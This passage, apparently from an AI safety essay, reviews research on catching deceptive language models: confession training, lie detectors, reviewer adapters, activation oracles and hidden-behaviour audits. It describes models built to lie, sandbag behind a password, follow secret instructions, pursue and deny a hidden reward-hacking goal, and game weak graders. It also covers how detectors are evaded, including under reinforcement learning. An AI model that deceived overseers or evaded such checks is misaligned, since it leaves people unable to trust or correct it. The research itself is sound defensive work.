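The researchers tested the confessions in situations unlike those in training. For each type of misbehaviour, a judge with instructions specific to it checked whether the confession mentioned it, so a model that had deliberately failed a test got no credit for confessing only to a poor tone. GPT-5 confessed fairly often before this training and slightly more often afterwards. On some tests it also became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done.

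One model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting texts with the wrong number of words per line. The grader was right about roughly half of these texts at first and got worse as the model improved. Over the same period, the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted every time that the word counts were wrong. But word counts are easy to check, so this doesn't show whether confessions would be as accurate about a fact that their judge couldn't check.

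When confessions were wrong, the researchers traced the mistakes to confusion or ambiguity. They found no case, before or after the training, in which the model had intentionally left something out.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks this makes it unclear whether the training worked better than simply asking for a confession. If the original model wasn't hiding anything, the training had no dishonesty to remove. He suspects the training made the confessions more thorough. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, agrees he may be right but doesn't rule out a gain in honesty. Wu also argues that, for most purposes, trying harder to get the correct answer is close to being more honest.

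A more thorough report would be useful to the security team whatever we call the improvement. But the distinction matters if the agent has learned to conceal something, because a more thorough agent might still conceal it. Marks would like to see confession training tested where a model without that training gives dishonest confessions. The word-count experiment might be such a case, but the researchers didn't run it without confession training. Wu expects the confessions would then have been much less accurate, but Marks doesn't.

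Marks also argues that honesty training generalises only if it includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest if it already says so. He reports that in another group's experiment, training a model to report honestly had almost no effect unless the researchers also trained it to lie in the answers it was reporting on.

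### Models that are built to lie

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, supply the kind of test Marks wants. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Their five settings use versions of Claude, two of them without any special training:

| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
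| Role pressure | Lies about facts because its instructions give it a role, such as campaign worker |
| Implied harm | Picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if the user seems to want to misuse it |
| Password | Does worse at maths unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret instruction | Obeys an encrypted instruction and denies knowing about it |
| Hidden objective | Exploits supposed flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes, and denies having such a goal |

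The researchers didn't let any method use labelled lies from these settings, since a team that can't check the agent's answers won't have such labels. They did allow training on unrelated examples of honesty.

In this experiment, mentioned earlier, honesty training nearly doubled the average honesty rate, and adding a prompt raised it further, to 65%. In the training examples, the model has instructions to deceive the user but admits this when asked. In one, a car-repair assistant is instructed to play down dangerous faults, and when the user asks whether it was minimising a brake problem, it admits that it was. The added prompt describes an "honest-only" mode that reveals the assistant's true intentions.

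The success of such general training fits Marks's explanation, because the examples show the model telling the truth under pressure to lie. To test whether any further training would make the models more honest by making them forget how to lie, the researchers trained them on code, ordinary instructions and web text, which improved honesty much less.

More elaborate methods did worse. Adding random noise to the model's activations helped only in the password setting. Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate honest persona that would have the assistant's knowledge without its tendency to lie. But the persona still lied sometimes, and training it made the ordinary assistant more honest too, so the two weren't really separate. They note that some of these methods might do better with more development.

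Honesty also varied widely between settings. With the best combination, it reached about 80% or more in three of the five. It improved least in the hidden objective setting, reaching 36% with honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. This setting is the most like a catastrophe check, because the questions are about the model's own goals. It is also the one where we know least about what the model could have reported.

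To detect lies, Wang and colleagues quoted a conversation back to the same model and asked whether the assistant had said anything false. This method had an average AUROC of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), which rose to 0.88 with the best honesty-trained model. So a model that has learned to lie about something may still recognise the lie in another context. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that coherent deception may not arise easily by default, but they made little effort to build models that would defend their lies consistently.

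On ordinary requests, most of these detectors flagged around 5% of responses. Some of the flagged responses contained errors, but if a check flagged 5% of the network agent's million actions, people would have to investigate 50,000 actions, which would take 12,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

### A reviewer inside the model

Despite the Anthropic result, Dietz and colleagues report a large success with a separate persona. They add a small set of weights, called an adapter, to the model and keep it off while the model writes its answer. Then they switch it on and insert a message such as "You are under investigation", and the model reviews its answer and ends the review with PASS or FAIL. The adapter can't affect the original answer, so researchers can make the reviewer as cautious as they like.

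The method is designed to address the human simulator problem. If an outsider could have written the training reviews from the answers alone, the persona might learn to imitate that outsider. The model therefore did each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged some kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews and could see which instructions produced each answer, so the reviews contained information that someone reading a single answer wouldn't have.

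The main test used an open version of the model with the hidden objective. The flaws that model exploits are fictional, so an outsider cannot know about them.

| Reviewer | Bad responses it caught | Good responses it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The same, with no training on topics related to reward hacking, using the model's own responses | 96.3% | 95.6% |

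The ordinary Llama model's results show how much a reviewer can detect from visible oddities alone. The improvement beyond that suggests that the adapter brings out something the trained model knows. Some reviews written with the adapter even named the reward model's preferences, such as giving a country's population in brackets when nobody had asked for it.

Half of the test responses were bad, which makes the method look better than it would if bad responses were rare. If only 100 in 10,000 were bad, the reviewer would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 465 good ones, so only 17% of its flags would be correct. The researchers trained each version once and reported results from the best of two to four review prompts.

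Overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87% when the adapter was active only during the review. This variant left the activations from the original answer unchanged, so it should have been ideal for reading the computation behind that answer. In the more accurate version, the adapter also changes how the model processes the conversation it is reviewing. That version may therefore have learned a good deal about how the model tends to misbehave without reading the exact computation that produced the answer.

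The reviewer was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case even an honest review would not flag it. An automated attacker could also get the reviewer to approve harmful answers, and needed about four attempts on average when it targeted the review. One simple addition to the review prompt stopped these attacks on a Qwen model for 50 attempts, but nothing the researchers tried helped with Gemma.

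It isn't clear why this persona worked and Anthropic's didn't. One of Anthropic's researchers suggested training on the same reviews but presenting them as ordinary answers to a user's follow-up question. If that worked equally well, the separate persona would be unnecessary, and the gain would come from making the model more honest in general.

### Is the model really lying?

All these tests assume that the model knows the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) questions this assumption for models that researchers have trained to lie. A model that learned to say the sky is green might now believe it, or might say it by reflex. The paper examines seven families of such models and finds little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A lie detector may therefore find nothing in such a model because the model isn't lying.

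Cooney and colleagues built 13 models for which there is better evidence of belief. One has learned to believe that its user is female. If the user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", the model reasons that it should use the feminine form and does so. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it decides in its reasoning to deny knowing, and then says it doesn't know. On tasks unlike those in training, the gender models used their hidden belief 60% of the time in one version and 78% in a newer one.

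The researchers compared lie detection on these models with lie detection on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
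| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Detectors that seemed nearly ready for use when tested on prompted lies were close to useless on trained ones. Their accuracy on prompted lies rose with model capability across 31 models, which ranged from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Nobody has established whether the same holds for trained lies.

A judge that read the models' written reasoning did much better, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, which made these models unusually well suited to that judge. This problem is hard to avoid because showing that a model secretly believes something requires a method that can already detect the belief in some setting. The most worrying lies would be those that no existing method can detect, so researchers couldn't confirm them or use them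 to build a test.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might help as one tool among many, but can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. The security team would need that kind of claim to rely on the agent's denial before connecting the agent to the network.

### Questions for the activations

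Instead of asking the agent to write an answer, the team could take the numbers inside the agent and have another model answer questions about them. This is close to ARC's reporter, the question-answerer in the diamond example, which can use the predictor's internal calculations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do it. An activation oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with an adapter. It works like this:

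1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations, $v_1,\dots,v_K$, at one layer.
2. They give the oracle a question, such as "Is this statement true?", along with $K$ placeholder symbols.
3. At each placeholder, after an early layer, they add the recorded activation to the oracle's own activation $h_i$, rescaled to the same length:

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

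4. The oracle answers in ordinary language.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. It had to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts and predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples used activations from a model with a secret.

The oracle could still recover some secrets. When models had learned to hint at a hidden word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. When models obeyed encoded instructions they wouldn't reveal, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that rely only on conversation with the model matched or beat the oracle on some tasks, but they need more adjustment for each task.

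These results are promising for a general tool, but the team needs to know whether a particular answer is right. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists current problems including invented answers, vagueness, and the difficulty of checking whether an answer reflects the activations. According to the paper, an oracle can also do well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text. Such an oracle could be a human simulator. Given the activations from configuration A, it might work out the contents of the proposal and then answer as any reader of it would, without mentioning the lost logs.

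An oracle can fail to report information that is present in the activations, so a missing answer isn't reassuring either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had further training.

### Searching for deliberately hidden behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a foreign government, and doesn't report it when asked. An AI investigator talks to the model, uses tools the researchers supply and guesses what the behaviour is. The best tools in the original tests used other models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. Models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations were harder to investigate than models that had learned it from documents.

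Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, improved on this by training models to describe themselves. They gave each of hundreds of copies of a model a known behaviour, then trained a single adapter that made all the copies describe their own behaviour. When they attached this adapter to new models, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Tools that examine a model's internals, including activation oracles, reached 44% at best.

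The investigator had ten guesses per model and was counted as successful if any of them was correct. The researchers knew the right answer, but the security team wouldn't, so it would have to follow up all ten. The adapter also reports behaviours the model doesn't have, often ones that appeared in the adapter's training. On the model with the hidden objective, it reported 16 of 52 specific behaviours, such as favouring certain kinds of answer, but never reported that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models. A team that corrected those 16 behaviours could easily leave the objective in place.

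In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested an adapter of the same kind on seven hidden behaviours in a smaller model. The adapter's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. Where it failed completely, it reported a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. So a confident report isn't evidence that the adapter works on the model being tested.

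Their alternative trains a new adapter for each suspect model. They compare the model's activations on its own training data with its activations on ordinary requests, and treat the average difference as the direction that represents what it learned. The adapter keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. This alone can cause a model that has learned to switch to French to answer in French instead of reporting that it does so. To counter this, they add a second term to the training objective that favours activations typical of plain English description.

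This detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. The reports also predicted some broad misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the training data. But the auditor needs that data, and it must include examples that bring out the behaviour. A company that had trained the network agent itself would have the data, but if reinforcement learning had taught the agent to redirect logs, someone would still have to find the episodes responsible.

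These tools make it easier to search for catastrophic situations, because a report such as "I sometimes help contractors get access they shouldn't have" shows the adversary where to look. The team can then confirm the behaviour on a copy of the network, and a false report wastes only some time. The tools are much less reliable for showing that an agent has no dangerous behaviour, since most of them sometimes miss behaviour that researchers deliberately planted, and the one method that found every hidden behaviour was tested on only seven.

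### Using the same check to train and to audit

Once the team has a check that works, it will be tempted to use the result in the reward, giving the agent a lower score if its review or activations indicate deception. Training then favours any change that stops the check from indicating deception. The agent could become honest or keep deceiving people in a way the check doesn't detect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this training produces an honest agent 80% of the time and an evasive one 20% of the time. Both pass the check, so a pass leaves the probability of an evasive agent at 20%. A second check, not used in training, might catch 90% of evasive agents and never flag an honest one. If the agent passes that check too, the probability falls to about 2.4%. This assumes that the second check uses different evidence, because if both checks are probes on the same activations, an agent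 that evades one may evade the other.

Confession training avoids some of this by leaving the task reward unchanged, but the agent then still earns 10 for configuration A. Even if the confession is honest, it does not discourage the behaviour. To do that, the team has to act on what the agent confesses, which again gives the agent a reason not to confess.

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their methods would still work as part of a reward, and Cooney and colleagues' models hadn't been trained against the detectors. In a 2026 study, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, penalised models during reinforcement learning when a detector found signs of deception in their activations. Some models stayed honest, but others continued to cheat undetected, either because they wrote text that the detector no longer recognised as deceptive or because their internal representations had changed.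 Models stayed honest when the penalty was strong enough and the training kept them close enough to the original model.

This is more encouraging than if training on a detector always ruined it. But the team would need to know how strong the remedy must be, which is hard to establish when they can't tell honest agents from evasive ones. Gao and colleagues had also found that keeping a policy close to its starting point prevented over-optimisation no better than stopping early, so the remedy may not work for every kind of reward.

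It is safer to keep at least one check out of training. Having a judge read the agent's written reasoning is an obvious candidate, because a judge that did so performed best in Cooney and colleagues' tests. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

Even a check that is never used in the reward can lose some of its value if the team retrains the agent after every failure and keeps the first version that passes. With the second check from the example, this does little harm if only 20% of the versions are evasive. If 90% are evasive, the check still catches most of them, but about 47% of the versions that pass will be evasive. After several failures in a row, the team should suspect its training method and trust the version that finally passes less.
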